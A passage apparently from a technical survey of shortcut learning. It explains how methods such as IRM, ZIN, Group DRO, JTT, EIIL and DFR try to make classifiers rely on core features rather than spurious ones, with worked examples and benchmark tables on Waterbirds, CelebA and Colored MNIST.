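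With μ = 0.1, for example, a shortcut with a = 0.7 and γ = 0.5 disappears once λ₂ reaches 9.6, while a nearly stable core feature with a = 0.5 and γ = 0.05 survives until λ₂ reaches 48, so any strength between the two would work. With small samples, chance differences between environments make the core feature look less stable, and in experiments it was damaged earlier with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192. IRM mostly shrinks features, but its effect does not always increase with λ and can jump when λ is large.

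They also note that a finite number of environments does not by itself determine how sensitive each feature is to changes of environment. Working this out requires further assumptions about the structure of the data or its causes.

More environments tend to help, even without an invariance penalty. In *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026), the gap between test and training error generally shrank as a pretrained network received data from more sources. The exceptions were photographs in PACS, where the results fluctuated, and clip art in OfficeHome, where the number of sources made less difference.

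### Using time or place to find the environments

Many datasets have no environment labels but do record when or where each example came from. Lin and colleagues, who proved that input-label pairs do not identify the core feature, propose using such an auxiliary variable Z to infer environments. Their method, ZIN, trains three things together: the main model, a function ρ that uses Z to divide the examples among K environments, and a separate classifier for each environment. The objective is

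min over Φ, ω and max over ρ, ω₁, …, ω_K of R(ω, Φ) + λ Σ_k [ R_k(ω, Φ) − R_k(ω_k, Φ) ]

where R is the error on all the data, R_k is the error on the examples assigned to environment k, ω is the shared classifier and ω_k is the classifier for environment k. The difference in brackets is how much environment k would gain from having its own classifier. If the representation Φ contains only core features, no environment gains anything. The maximisation looks for the division that makes the shared classifier look worst, and the minimisation looks for features that do well under any such division.

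Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN selects exactly the core features if Z meets two conditions. They use H for the uncertainty that remains about the label once certain information is known.

- Z preserves the core features: H(Y | core features, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | core features) for every ρ, so no division based on Z makes them unstable.
- Z exposes every shortcut: for each shortcut feature, some ρ makes H(Y | shortcut, ρ(Z)) smaller than H(Y | shortcut) by at least a fixed amount.

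On Colored MNIST, a variable that revealed the environment would meet both conditions. Knowing the colour leaves 0.610 bits of uncertainty about the label, and knowing the environment as well lowers this to 0.595. Knowing the shape leaves 0.811 bits, whether or not the environment is known.

The conditions are also necessary for ZIN to work. If Z fails to preserve the core features, ZIN drops some of them, and if Z fails to expose a shortcut, ZIN keeps it. Both directions rest on technical assumptions, for example that every feature adds some information about the label. The proofs cover some linear models and the selection of features from a list, but not the general nonlinear networks that most applications use.

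ρ must not depend on the labels, because it has to preserve the core features. A ρ that used the labels might put every digit whose shape matches its label in one environment and all the others in a second. Shape would then always be right in the first environment and always wrong in the second, while colour would be right 85% of the time in both, so the method would discard shape and keep colour. Methods that infer environments from a biased model's errors carry the same risk.

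Choosing Z takes knowledge of the problem. For example, pneumonia is more common in winter, so unless the X-ray settles the diagnosis, the month it was taken adds information about the label and violates the condition. A developer cannot check the condition directly without already knowing the core features.

In one simulation, the shortcut became less reliable halfway through a period of time, and ZIN used the time of each example as Z. The core feature matched the label in 90% of examples, while the shortcut matched it in 99.9% in the first half and 70% in the second. In the worst test environment, ZIN was 85.4% accurate, compared with 85.5% for IRM given the true environments and 57.3% for standard training. When the shortcut matched the label in 90% of second-half examples, making the halves more alike, accuracy fell to 75.9% for ZIN and 76.5% for IRM.

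Lin and colleagues also tested ZIN on real data:

- **House prices.** They trained on houses built up to 1950, tested on newer ones, and used the year of construction as Z. ZIN's mean squared error in the worst test period was 0.48, compared with 0.67 for standard training and 0.68 for IRM with ten-year segments as environments.
- **CelebA.** The task was to recognise smiling in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the shortcut. With one auxiliary attribute, ZIN did no better than standard training in the worst case (47.6% for both). With seven, such as whether the person looked young or wore glasses, it reached 67.3%. IRM, which received the gender labels, reached 75.0%.
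- **Land cover.** Models learned to classify land from satellite data outside Africa and were then tested on Africa. Standard training scored 58.3%, ZIN with climate data 62.5%, and ZIN with latitude and longitude 66.1%. Climate helps to predict land cover, so it violates the first condition.

### How different do the environments have to be?

ZIN was less accurate when the halves were more alike, which fits Zhou and colleagues' main argument that the differences between environments matter more than the number of environments. In their basic model, k of an input's d dimensions carry core features. The label Y is a weighted sum of the core features plus noise. Each shortcut feature in environment e is Y multiplied by a coefficient, plus noise, and only these coefficients change between environments.

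They measure diversity with a separation parameter γ. For given values of the core features, each shortcut feature has an average in every environment, and the averages of some shortcut features differ more between environments than others. γ is the root mean square of the largest such difference, taken over all values of the core features. In the basic model, γ is the most that any coefficient varies between environments. If one shortcut's coefficient is 0.2 in one environment and 0.8 in another, and no other coefficient varies more, γ is 0.6.

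If no coefficient varies across environments, every candidate set of features passes the test for invariance, so the core features cannot be identified at any sample size.

A positive γ is not enough, because one shortcut may vary a great deal while others stay fixed. Zhou and colleagues therefore collect the differences between environments in a matrix

F = Σ_{e<e'} (μ_e − μ_e')(μ_e − μ_e')ᵀ

where μ_e is the list of shortcut coefficients in environment e. If F has full rank, d − k, every combination of shortcuts varies between at least two environments, and the core features are identifiable except in rare cases where effects cancel exactly. The rank of F is at most the number of environments minus one, so this condition requires at least d − k + 1 environments. That is the same count as for IRM in the linear case.

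The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The main simulations by Zhou and colleagues had 20 features, 4 of them core. The condition would require 17 environments, but the simulations used only four. The simulated features were separate coordinates that a method could keep or discard one at a time, so combinations of shortcuts were less of a problem.

When the environments do vary enough in every direction, the model has a critical sample size per environment:

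n* = C · k(d − k) / (Eγ²)

where E is the number of environments and C depends on the noise and the scale of the data. With fewer than half of n* examples per environment, every method has a substantial error on some problem of this kind. With more than twice n*, some method's squared error shrinks in proportion to n*/n. For a fixed γ, doubling the number of environments halves the data needed from each but leaves the total unchanged. Doubling γ cuts the total to a quarter.

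In the simulations, diversity had a strong effect. The share of core features among those selected rose from 0.20 to 1.0 as γ increased from 0.1 to 0.6. With 4 core features out of 20, a random choice would average 0.20, so the method did no better than chance at γ = 0.1. Other changes helped less. Increasing the sample from 200 to 2,000 raised the share from 0.70 to 1.0, and making the signal ten times as strong relative to the noise raised it from 0.75 to 0.93.

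### Identifiable but hard to find

Zhou and colleagues' proof that an identifiable core feature can be too slow to find rests on an assumption about a different problem. In that problem, a label depends on a long list of inputs only through one hidden combination of a few of them. A moderate number of examples is enough to score any proposed combination, but by assumption no fast algorithm can find the right one. ("Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.)

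They turn this into a shortcut problem in three steps:

1. Draw data for the hidden-combination problem separately in each environment. Two environments are enough.
2. Add one shortcut feature, equal to the label times a coefficient that differs between environments, plus noise.
3. Score every candidate direction by how well it predicts the label, minus a penalty if its relation to the label varies between environments.

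The hidden combination has the highest score, so the core feature is identifiable. An exhaustive search over a fine grid of directions finds it from a moderate number of examples, but the number of directions to check grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A fast algorithm that found the core feature would also find the hidden combination, which contradicts the assumption that no fast algorithm can find that combination.

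The assumption resembles a standard conjecture about finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a large random network, but Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the assumption follows directly from known results based on that conjecture. They also show that averaging is enough to find the combination in a simple linear version, where the label's correlation with each input reveals it. The hardness result therefore does not apply to every identifiable problem, and it concerns a different model from the one used in the formula for n*.

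The difficulty in this construction also comes mostly from predicting the label without the shortcut, rather than from telling core features and shortcuts apart. The added shortcut is a single input whose correlation with the label visibly changes across environments, so it would be easy to remove. The theorem supports the claim that invariant features can be hard to find, but it is weaker evidence that shortcuts are the cause.

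A separate experiment compared fast methods with exhaustive search on artificial data with many misleading features. The best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. Exhaustive search is practical at this size because there are only 4,845 ways to choose 4 features from 20. It would be impractical for choosing 20 features from 100, since there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to do so.

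Fast methods can succeed when the problem has helpful structure, for example when each shortcut's correlation with the label varies noticeably between environments while each core feature's correlation stays the same. A developer can then compute every feature's correlation in each environment and discard the features whose correlations vary.

### Diversity in real datasets

On Colored MNIST with γ set to 0.4, Zhou and colleagues compared IRM with a model given only grey images. With 500 training examples, the grey model scored 82% on out-of-distribution data, IRM 72% and standard training 69%. With 2,000 examples, the scores were 93%, 91% and 90%, in the same order. This must be an easier version of the dataset, because label noise in the original limits a shape-only model to 75%. The shrinking gap is consistent with a critical sample size, but it does not prove that the problem is computationally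 hard, because the grey model had a different input.

They then compared low and high diversity on three datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy as a percentage. Group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the error on the worst group.

| Dataset | Method | Low diversity | High diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Standard training | 54 | 76 | 22 |
| Colored MNIST | IRM | 61 | 84 | 23 |
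| CelebA | Standard training | 76 | 89 | 13 |
| CelebA | IRM | 82 | 90 | 8 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 85 | 91 | 6 |
| Waterbirds | Standard training | 68 | 84 | 16 |
| Waterbirds | IRM | 74 | 86 | 12 |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 79 | 87 | 8 |

For CelebA and Waterbirds, Zhou and colleagues used the strength of the bias shared by all environments as a proxy for diversity, rather than measuring γ. They set this strength to 0.9 in the low-diversity setting and zero in the high-diversity setting. A weaker shortcut is easier to avoid even for a method that ignores environments, and standard training improved the most on both datasets. These results therefore do not separate the benefit of diverse environments from the benefit of having more counterexamples.

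The Colored MNIST experiments varied the difference between environments, with γ at 0 and 0.8. Standard training, which doesn't use environment labels, gained nearly as much from the increase as IRM did. IRM was already seven points ahead when γ was 0, where the environment labels carry no information about which feature is core, so that lead must have come from something else. It grew by only one point when γ was 0.8. The simulations are much better evidence for the theory than these benchmarks.

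Zhou and colleagues suggest training a standard model first, then measuring the range of each internal feature's correlation with the label across environments. The median range rose from 0.12 to 0.45 on Colored MNIST, from 0.18 to 0.38 on CelebA and from 0.22 to 0.42 on Waterbirds as worst-group accuracy improved. They recommend checking this diversity before blaming an algorithm, and collecting more varied environments if it is low. A high median is harder to interpret, because hospitals that diagnose pneumonia by different criteria would also produce one. The core feature's relation to the label would vary between them, and invariant learning might then discard the feature that a radiologist wants the model to use.

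## What do the practical methods take for granted?

Many datasets come from a single source or lack a record of where each example came from, so there are no environments to compare. The most widely used remedies are meant for such data. Some rely on labels for the shortcut itself. Others use a model's mistakes to guess which examples contradict the shortcut, and still others start from a rough assumption about what the core feature looks like.

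### With labels for the shortcut

Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, requires the group of every training example. It minimises

max over g of (average error on the examples in group g)

A model that follows the background misclassifies nearly all 56 waterbirds on land, so training has to reduce that group's error.

The objective loses its effect once a network has memorised the 56 images, because the error is then zero in all groups. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) notes that Group DRO can overfit small groups and requires strong regularisation, such as a heavy penalty on large weights. Group DRO also requires counterexamples. If the shortcut and the class were completely correlated, two of the four groups would be empty, and the group labels would add nothing to the class labels. A shortcut that nobody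 labelled can also survive, because it may work equally well in all the labelled groups.

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) needs far fewer group labels. According to *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), a developer first trains a network in the standard way, then freezes everything except the last layer, which computes the answer as a weighted sum of the network's internal features. The developer then uses logistic regression to find new weights for that layer on a small set of images in which the groups are balanced. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), which introduced DFR, points out that this largely reduces the shortcut problem to a linear one.

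DFR works only if the network already contains the core feature. If the network never learned to tell a duck from a sparrow, reweighting its features won't help. Running DFR can also test this assumption. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* measures how much information about the core feature a network contains by retraining the last layer on data where the shortcut no longer works.

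### Treating mistakes as signs of a shortcut

Learning from Failure (LfF) and Just Train Twice (JTT) need no group labels for the training set. Both assume that networks learn the shortcut before the core feature, so the examples a network misclassifies early in training are the ones that contradict the shortcut.

LfF trains two models side by side. The biased model uses the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual logarithmic loss, this multiplies each example's influence by p^q. If q is 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its influence and one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%, so the model gets better at what it already finds easy and neglects the rest. The final model then weights each example by

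log p_B / (log p_B + log p_F)

where p_B and p_F are the probabilities that the biased and final models give to the correct label. Suppose the final model gives 0.7 to each of two images. If the biased model gives 0.95 to one and 0.05 to the other, their weights are 0.13 and 0.89.

*Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) is a simpler method. It trains an initial model in the standard way but stops early, and collects the training examples that this model gets wrong. It then trains a final model from scratch on data that contain each of these examples many times and every other example once.

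They compared the methods on Waterbirds and three other datasets. In this version of CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, with gender as the shortcut. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words are a shortcut to "contradicts". In CivilComments, the task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and mentions of certain demographic groups are the shortcut. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

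| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| LfF | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

On average, JTT closes 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between standard training and Group DRO. It also lowers average accuracy, which fell from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA.

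Liu and colleagues also examined the error set, the examples that the initial model got wrong. On Waterbirds, it contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), but these made up only 19.1% of the set. Their figures imply that about half of the set was waterbirds on water, which do not contradict the shortcut. Liu and colleagues suspect that the initial model gets these wrong because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered the final model's worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Some of JTT's benefit on this dataset therefore comes from correcting the imbalance between labels rather than the reliance on background.

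The method also depends on how long the initial model trains. The final model did well when the initial model trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data, and worse when it trained for much less or much more. An initial model that trains too long memorises the counterexamples, which leaves the error set empty. When Liu and colleagues updated the error set every 20 passes during the second stage, using the final model's own errors, worst-group accuracy was 72.1%, no better than standard training. One possible reason is that once a model begins to use the core feature, its mistakes change and no longer reveal the shortcut.

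### Just Train Twice on 100 examples

The initial model may not rely on the shortcut. Suppose colour matches the label in 90 of 100 examples and shape, the shortcut, matches it in 80, independently of each other. A model trained in the standard way relies on colour and gets 10 examples wrong. JTT then includes each of those examples 20 times in the data for the final model.

| Features that match the label | Examples | Initial model | Copies in the second stage |
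|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 72 | Right | 72 |
| Colour only | 18 | Right | 18 |
| Shape only | 8 | Wrong | 160 |
| Neither | 2 | Wrong | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 90 right | 290 |

In the second stage, colour matches the label in 90 of the 290 examples (31%), and shape matches it in 232 (80%). The final model therefore relies on shape.

If the task is to recognise digits, then colour was the shortcut and this is a success. On new data where colour matches the label only 10% of the time, accuracy rises from 10% to 80%.

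Now suppose every number in the table stays the same, but the 100 examples are photographs of tomatoes and the task is to tell ripe ones from unripe ones. Colour is the core feature, so the initial model was right to use it. Its 10 mistakes come from tomatoes that someone mislabelled or that ripen to an unusual colour. JTT still gives those tomatoes more weight, and the final model uses shape instead of colour. If shape matches the label in only 10% of new photographs, accuracy falls from 90% to 10%.

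This harm can occur only if the core feature sometimes fails to match the label. If the initial model had relied on a core feature that always matched the label, it would have made no mistakes, and the second stage would have been ordinary training.

The number of copies also determines which feature the final model follows. With only two copies of each mistake, there are 16 "shape only" examples and 18 "colour only" ones, so the model still follows colour. With more than 36 copies, the "neither" examples outnumber the 72 where both features match, and the best rule is to predict the opposite of shape and colour whenever they agree. The developer therefore has to choose a number between these extremes, and the training data give no reason to prefer 20 copies to one.

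### Inferring environments from a model's errors

EIIL also starts from a reference model that is assumed to rely on the shortcut. It splits the training data into two groups so that the relation between the model's predictions and the label differs as much as possible from one group to the other, and then treats the groups as environments.

In the example above, this puts the 90 examples where colour matches the label in one group and the other 10 in a second group. Colour then looks unstable and shape does not, so invariant learning keeps shape, even when colour is the core feature. This is why EIIL succeeded on Colored MNIST and failed on MCOLOR.

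Even with a reference model that follows the shortcut, the split may not be good enough. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, prove that the groups have to meet two criteria:

- **Falsity exposure.** Any function of the shortcuts that predicts the label must predict it differently in different groups. Otherwise, invariant learning has no reason to drop it.
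- **Label balance.** The labels must occur in the same proportions in every group. If one label is common in one group and rare in the other, the same core feature implies different probabilities in the two groups and looks unstable.

Colored MNIST meets both criteria because it has a single shortcut with two values and its labels are balanced. On MultiNLI, the second criterion is far from met. Chen and colleagues found that one label was 2.87 times as common as another in one of EIIL's groups, but only 0.17 times as common in the other group.

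The first criterion fails when there are two shortcuts. Suppose a digit's colour matches the label 90% of the time, its background pattern matches 80% of the time, and the two are independent given the label. The reference model relies on colour, the stronger shortcut, so the split separates the examples where colour matches the label from those where it doesn't. The pattern still matches the label 80% of the time in both groups, so invariant learning removes colour and keeps the pattern.

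Experiments with two shortcuts show similar failures. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) lists percentage accuracies for digits on a background with one colour on the left and another on the right, both correlated with the label in training.

| Method | Both colours match the label | Only the left matches | Only the right matches | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
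| Standard training | 100.0 | 97.2 | 30.3 | 5.2 |
| LfF | 99.6 | 4.7 | 98.6 | 5.1 |
| EIIL | 100.0 | 97.2 | 70.8 | 10.9 |

Standard training relied mainly on the left colour. LfF completely removed that reliance but relied on the right colour instead, and it did worse than standard training when averaged over the four columns. EIIL did better than both but still misclassified nearly 90% of the digits where neither colour helped.

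Chen and colleagues form groups differently, using the reference model's predictions to sort examples until those predictions are independent of the label within each group. They then reweight the labels to balance them. They prove that this is sufficient if the reference model is ideal, but a developer still has to find a model that captures only the shortcuts.

### Destroying the core feature

A more direct way to build a biased model is to remove the core feature from its input. Puli and colleagues call this a semantic corruption. For example, cutting a photograph of a bird into small squares and shuffling them destroys the bird's outline but leaves much of the water or foliage visible. Any model that can still predict the label must be using something other than the outline.

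The predictions of this model can then serve as weights for the original images. If T(x) is the corrupted version of an input x, each example gets the weight

p(y) / p(y | T(x))

Suppose the two labels are equally common and the shuffled squares predict "waterbird" with 90% confidence for water scenes. A waterbird in such a scene gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a landbird gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. Of 100 water scenes, the 90 waterbirds then have a total weight of 50, as do the 10 landbirds, so the water no longer predicts the label.

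The weights are exactly right under two conditions. The corruption must destroy the core feature, so that the corrupted input contains no information about it beyond what the shortcut's value gives. It must also preserve the shortcut, so that the shortcut's value adds no information about the label beyond what the corrupted input gives.

Puli and colleagues give an example where shuffling the input removes the feature that determines the label but preserves the shortcut. The label is 1, 2 or 3, and the shortcut is a number z. The input is three copies of z, with the sign flipped on the copy whose position is the label. If z is 4 and the label is 2, for instance, the input is (4, −4, 4). Shuffling the three numbers hides the flipped copy's original position, but their product is still −z³, which reveals z.

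When the conditions hold only roughly, the error is limited. Puli and colleagues prove that the weighted data differ from ideal data, in which shortcut and label are independent, by at most m·ε, where ε is the typical difference between the predictions of a model trained on corrupted inputs and one trained on the shortcut itself. The factor m is large if the model trained on corrupted inputs gives very low probabilities to some labels that do occur. A developer without shortcut labels cannot measure ε, so choosing a corruption depends on knowing what form the core feature takes. Shuffling would be a poor choice for telling apart birds that differ in plumage, because the plumage is still visible within the shuffled squares, and the weights would cancel its relation to the label along with the shortcut's.

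They tested several corruptions with NURD, an earlier method of theirs that uses such weights. In their version of the Waterbirds task, 90% of birds appear on their usual background in training, but only 10% do in testing. The X-ray task is to detect an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the enlarged hearts come from one collection and 90% of the healthy ones from another, and the test data reverse these proportions. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

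| Input to the biased model | Waterbirds | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| True shortcut labels | 87.2 | 81.7 |
| Squares shuffled | 86.9 | 77.0 |
| Centre masked | 86.9 | 78.7 |
| Low frequencies removed | 83.5 | 76.0 |
| Bright pixels removed | 86.9 | 71.0 |
| Random noise added | 82.0 | 69.0 |
| Random crop | 73.7 | 59.9 |
| No biased model (standard training) | 68.0 | 65.3 |

On Waterbirds, three of the corruptions work almost as well as the true labels. The X-rays are harder, and the best result there comes from masking everything except a border 14 pixels wide, where no heart is visible but traces of the source remain. Puli and colleagues included noise and cropping as comparisons that do not target the core feature, but noise still achieves most of the gain on Waterbirds. That dataset is therefore an easy test of the idea.

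Using shuffled squares to train the initial model also improved JTT, from 86.5% to 89.0% worst-group accuracy on the standard version of Waterbirds.

For language inference, the test set was HANS, sentence pairs designed to expose models that judge by overlapping words. Shuffling a sentence in chunks of three words destroys much of its meaning but keeps the overlap. Puli and colleagues trained a biased model on sentences shuffled this way, then used it in a method that gives more weight to the examples the biased model gets wrong. Accuracy on HANS rose from 63.6% to 68.4%, close to the 69.3% that the same method reached with the shortcuts supplied by hand. Hiding one of the two sentences instead gave only 65.2%. This also destroys the core feature, but it removes the overlap too, so the biased model cannot learn the shortcut that HANS tests for.

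### A long list of possible shortcuts

Hospitals often record many details about each patient and scan, and any of them might mark a shortcut. Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, use these details as auxiliary labels to find out which ones do. In their example, detecting diabetic retinopathy (an eye disease) from photographs of the retina, the labels might include the type of camera and the patient's age, sex and medical history.

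Balancing the data on all of these at once is impractical. Ten yes-or-no labels have 1,024 combinations, and each would have to occur both with and without the disease. Zheng and Makar therefore apply two tests to every auxiliary label:

1. Given all the other auxiliary labels, does this one still carry information about the disease? If not, drop it.
2. Given the disease and the other auxiliary labels, does the photograph still carry information about this one? If not, drop it too.

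High sugar intake, for example, can cause the disease but probably does not change the photograph in any other way, so the second test removes it. Camera quality changes the photograph directly, so it passes both tests if it is also correlated with the disease. A photograph has too many pixels for a reliable statistical test, so Zheng and Makar train a model on one part of the data to predict the auxiliary labels from the image, and run the second test on its predictions for the other part. They then weight the examples so that the disease is independent of the remaining labels.

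The best predictor on the weighted data provably depends only on the core feature if the causal assumptions hold. The disease and the shortcuts must both affect the image, and neither may cause the other. Age might violate this if it changes the retina and also raises the risk of disease. Every combination of the disease and the relevant shortcuts must also occur, which again rules out complete correlation. The method cannot detect unrecorded shortcuts.

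### Supervision through the validation set

JTT and LfF use no group labels in training, but they have settings, such as the number of copies in the example above. Developers choose settings by trying several and comparing the results on a validation set, which is data kept out of training. For the table of results on four datasets, Liu and colleagues chose the settings by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels for the validation set. They also report results without those labels, with the settings chosen by average accuracy. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent.

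| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by average | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

Without group labels for the validation data, both methods do worse than the standard training in the earlier table. Liu and colleagues had also chosen the settings for that standard training by worst-group accuracy.

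The 100 examples explain the drop. The colour model has the higher average accuracy on the validation data, just as it does in training, so a developer who tunes JTT by average accuracy will include each misclassified training example only once, which makes JTT the same as standard training. If the validation set has labels for colour, the developer sees that the colour model gets every example wrong in the groups where colour disagrees with the label, while the shape model is right 80% of the time in all groups. If the groups are instead based on shape, the colour model looks better, because it scores 90% in every group while the shape model scores 0% in its worst group. The developer therefore learns which feature to distrust from the group labels on the validation set, since the training data lack this information.

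Very few labels can be enough. JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues cut the validation set to 119 images, though it fell to 76.0% with half that number. This helps only developers who already know what the shortcut is and can label about a hundred images.

In *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) measure this loss with a ratio they call the "price of unawareness". It is the best worst-group accuracy a method reached with any of the settings tried, divided by its worst-group accuracy with the settings chosen by average validation accuracy. For JTT on Waterbirds the ratio was 1.36. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 44.5%, no better than the 44.9% of standard training. They also noticed that a network's accuracy on ordinary validation images falls for a while as it unlearns the shortcut, so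 a rule that stops training when average accuracy declines can stop it at the wrong moment.

Targeted Augmentations for Bias Mitigation (TAB) avoids the problem of choosing extra settings by having none. It records each training example's error throughout training, divides each class into two clusters by these histories, and repeats examples from the smaller cluster until the two are equal in size. TAB scored 55.9% on Waterbirds. On CelebA it scored 40.0%, compared with 34.8% for standard training and 85.7% for Group DRO. TAB still assumes that the smaller cluster consists largely of counterexamples. On both datasets, the smaller clusters contained about 41% of all counterexamples.

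Other methods receive similar help. Puli and colleagues tuned NURD on validation data weighted to make the shortcut and the label independent, and tuned the language models on 1,000 examples from the HANS training data. The main method of De Moura Matos and colleagues uses shortcut labels to decide which neurons to remove from a trained network. On CivilComments, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.4% when they used a validation set to choose which version of the network to keep, but 67.9% when they kept the last version.

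A validation set can also help without group labels, if its makers balanced it. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) looks for internal features that lead a network to give the same answer for examples of different classes, then retrains the last layer not to use them. It reports 90.8% on Waterbirds without group labels, but it retrained on half of the validation set, in which the background is independent of the type of bird. Retraining on training images instead gave little improvement over standard training. DFR, with class labels in place of group labels, scored 90.3% on the same validation images, but only 72.2% on CelebA.

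### What less supervision costs

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses neither group labels nor retraining. It starts with a trained network and a held-out set of images with ordinary class labels. It breaks the network's internal activity into about ten recurring patterns for each class, such as one that responds to open water. For each image the network misclassified, the method calculates how the network's internal activity would have to change to correct the answer.

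Suppose the network fails to recognize a waterbird on land. The bird is in the picture, so the network is probably missing the water, and the correction adds the water pattern. If the network mistakes a landbird on water for a waterbird, the correction removes that pattern. Vitry and colleagues score each pattern by how consistently corrections add or remove it in these ways, and suppress the high-scoring patterns whenever the network classifies a new image. They compare the resulting worst-group accuracy with published figures for other methods.

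| Method | Group labels | Retraining | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | None | 45.9 | 43.4 |
| Suppressing patterns | None | None | 63.8 | 53.8 |
| JTT | Validation set | Whole network | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | Whole network | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| DFR | Validation set | Last layer | 92.9 | 88.3 |

The Waterbirds column exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by doing without group labels, because the first two figures come from a ResNet-18 and the other three from a ResNet-50, a larger network. Standard training reached 72.6% in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, so JTT gained 14.1 points over its own baseline, compared with 17.9 for suppressing patterns. With a ResNet-18, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues got only 68.5% from Group DRO, although their training setup differed in other ways too. On CelebA, all five figures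 come from a ResNet-50, and the methods with group labels still score at least 27 points above the 53.8% figure.

The method also still relies on some supervision. Vitry and colleagues used experiments where they knew the true backgrounds to choose the size of the image patches and the score above which they suppress a pattern. They reused these settings on CelebA, so the smaller gain there is better evidence of what to expect from an unknown shortcut. On a coloured version of MNIST, suppression did not reliably help, possibly because the patterns for colour and shape overlapped. Suppression also lowered the accuracy of a network trained on data without a shortcut. Like JTT, the method assumes that the network's mistakes come from a shortcut.

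The table below lists what each method adds to the training data and when it fails.

| Method | What the developer supplies | What has to be true | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | The group of every training example | The labels cover the shortcut that matters, and no group is empty | An unlabelled shortcut, complete correlation, or a network that memorises small groups |
| DFR | A small set in which the shortcut does not predict the label | Standard training has already learned the core feature | A core feature missing from the network, or a retraining set that still contains the shortcut |
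| LfF | Group labels for choosing settings | The easy examples are those where the shortcut works | A core feature that is easier to learn, or a second shortcut |
| JTT | Group labels for choosing settings | The initial model's mistakes are mostly counterexamples | Noisy labels combined with an initial model that uses the core feature |
| EIIL | A reference model that follows the shortcut | Every shortcut varies between the inferred groups, and the labels are balanced | A reference model that follows the core feature, or a second shortcut |
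| Semantic corruptions | Knowledge of the form the core feature takes | The corruption destroys the core feature and preserves the shortcut | Core information that survives, or a shortcut that does not |
| Auxiliary labels | A list of recorded attributes that includes the shortcuts | The shortcuts affect the input but do not cause the label | A shortcut that nobody recorded, or one that causes the label |
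| TAB | Nothing beyond class labels | Counterexamples dominate the smaller cluster of error histories | Difficult or mislabelled examples that form the smaller cluster |
| Suppressing patterns | Held-out images with class labels | The network's mistakes come from the shortcut, which has its own internal pattern | A network that already uses the core feature, or patterns that mix the two |

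## Can training several different models postpone the choice?

JTT and EIIL rely during training on a guess about which feature is unreliable, and a wrong guess makes the model worse. Diversification delays that decision. A developer trains several models that all fit the training data but rely on different features, then uses outside information to pick one. On Waterbirds, one model might rely on the background and another on the bird.

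Training the same network several times from different random starts doesn't usually produce models that rely on different features. Every copy has the same simplicity bias, so they all tend to settle on the same feature. The training objective has to encourage the models to differ.

### Penalising models that respond to the same features

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, compare models by their input gradients. A model's input gradient lists how much its score for the predicted class would change if each input value rose slightly, so it indicates which parts of the input the model is using. For two models g₁ and g₂ and a training example x, the measure of similarity is

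δ(x) = ∇g₁(x) · ∇g₂(x)

This product is large when both models respond to the same values in the same direction, and zero when they respond to separate parts of the input. Training minimises the sum of the models' ordinary errors plus λ times the similarity of every pair at every training example. The models then give the same answers on the training examples, but their answers diverge as inputs move away from those examples.

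The main test extends the two-part collages of digits and photographs to four parts. Each image combines a handwritten digit, a photographed house number, an item of clothing and a small photograph of an object, and all four parts predict the label perfectly in training. In each of the four test sets, only one part still predicts the label. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the best model in each collection. The top row gives the accuracy the same small network can reach when only one part predicts the label in training.

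| Models | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One informative part in training | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |
| 32 ordinary models | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| 8 diverse models | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
| 32 diverse models | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 96 diverse models | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |

All 32 ordinary models used the digit and did no better than chance on the other parts. The diverse collections contained models for all four parts, and each model was typically good on only one.

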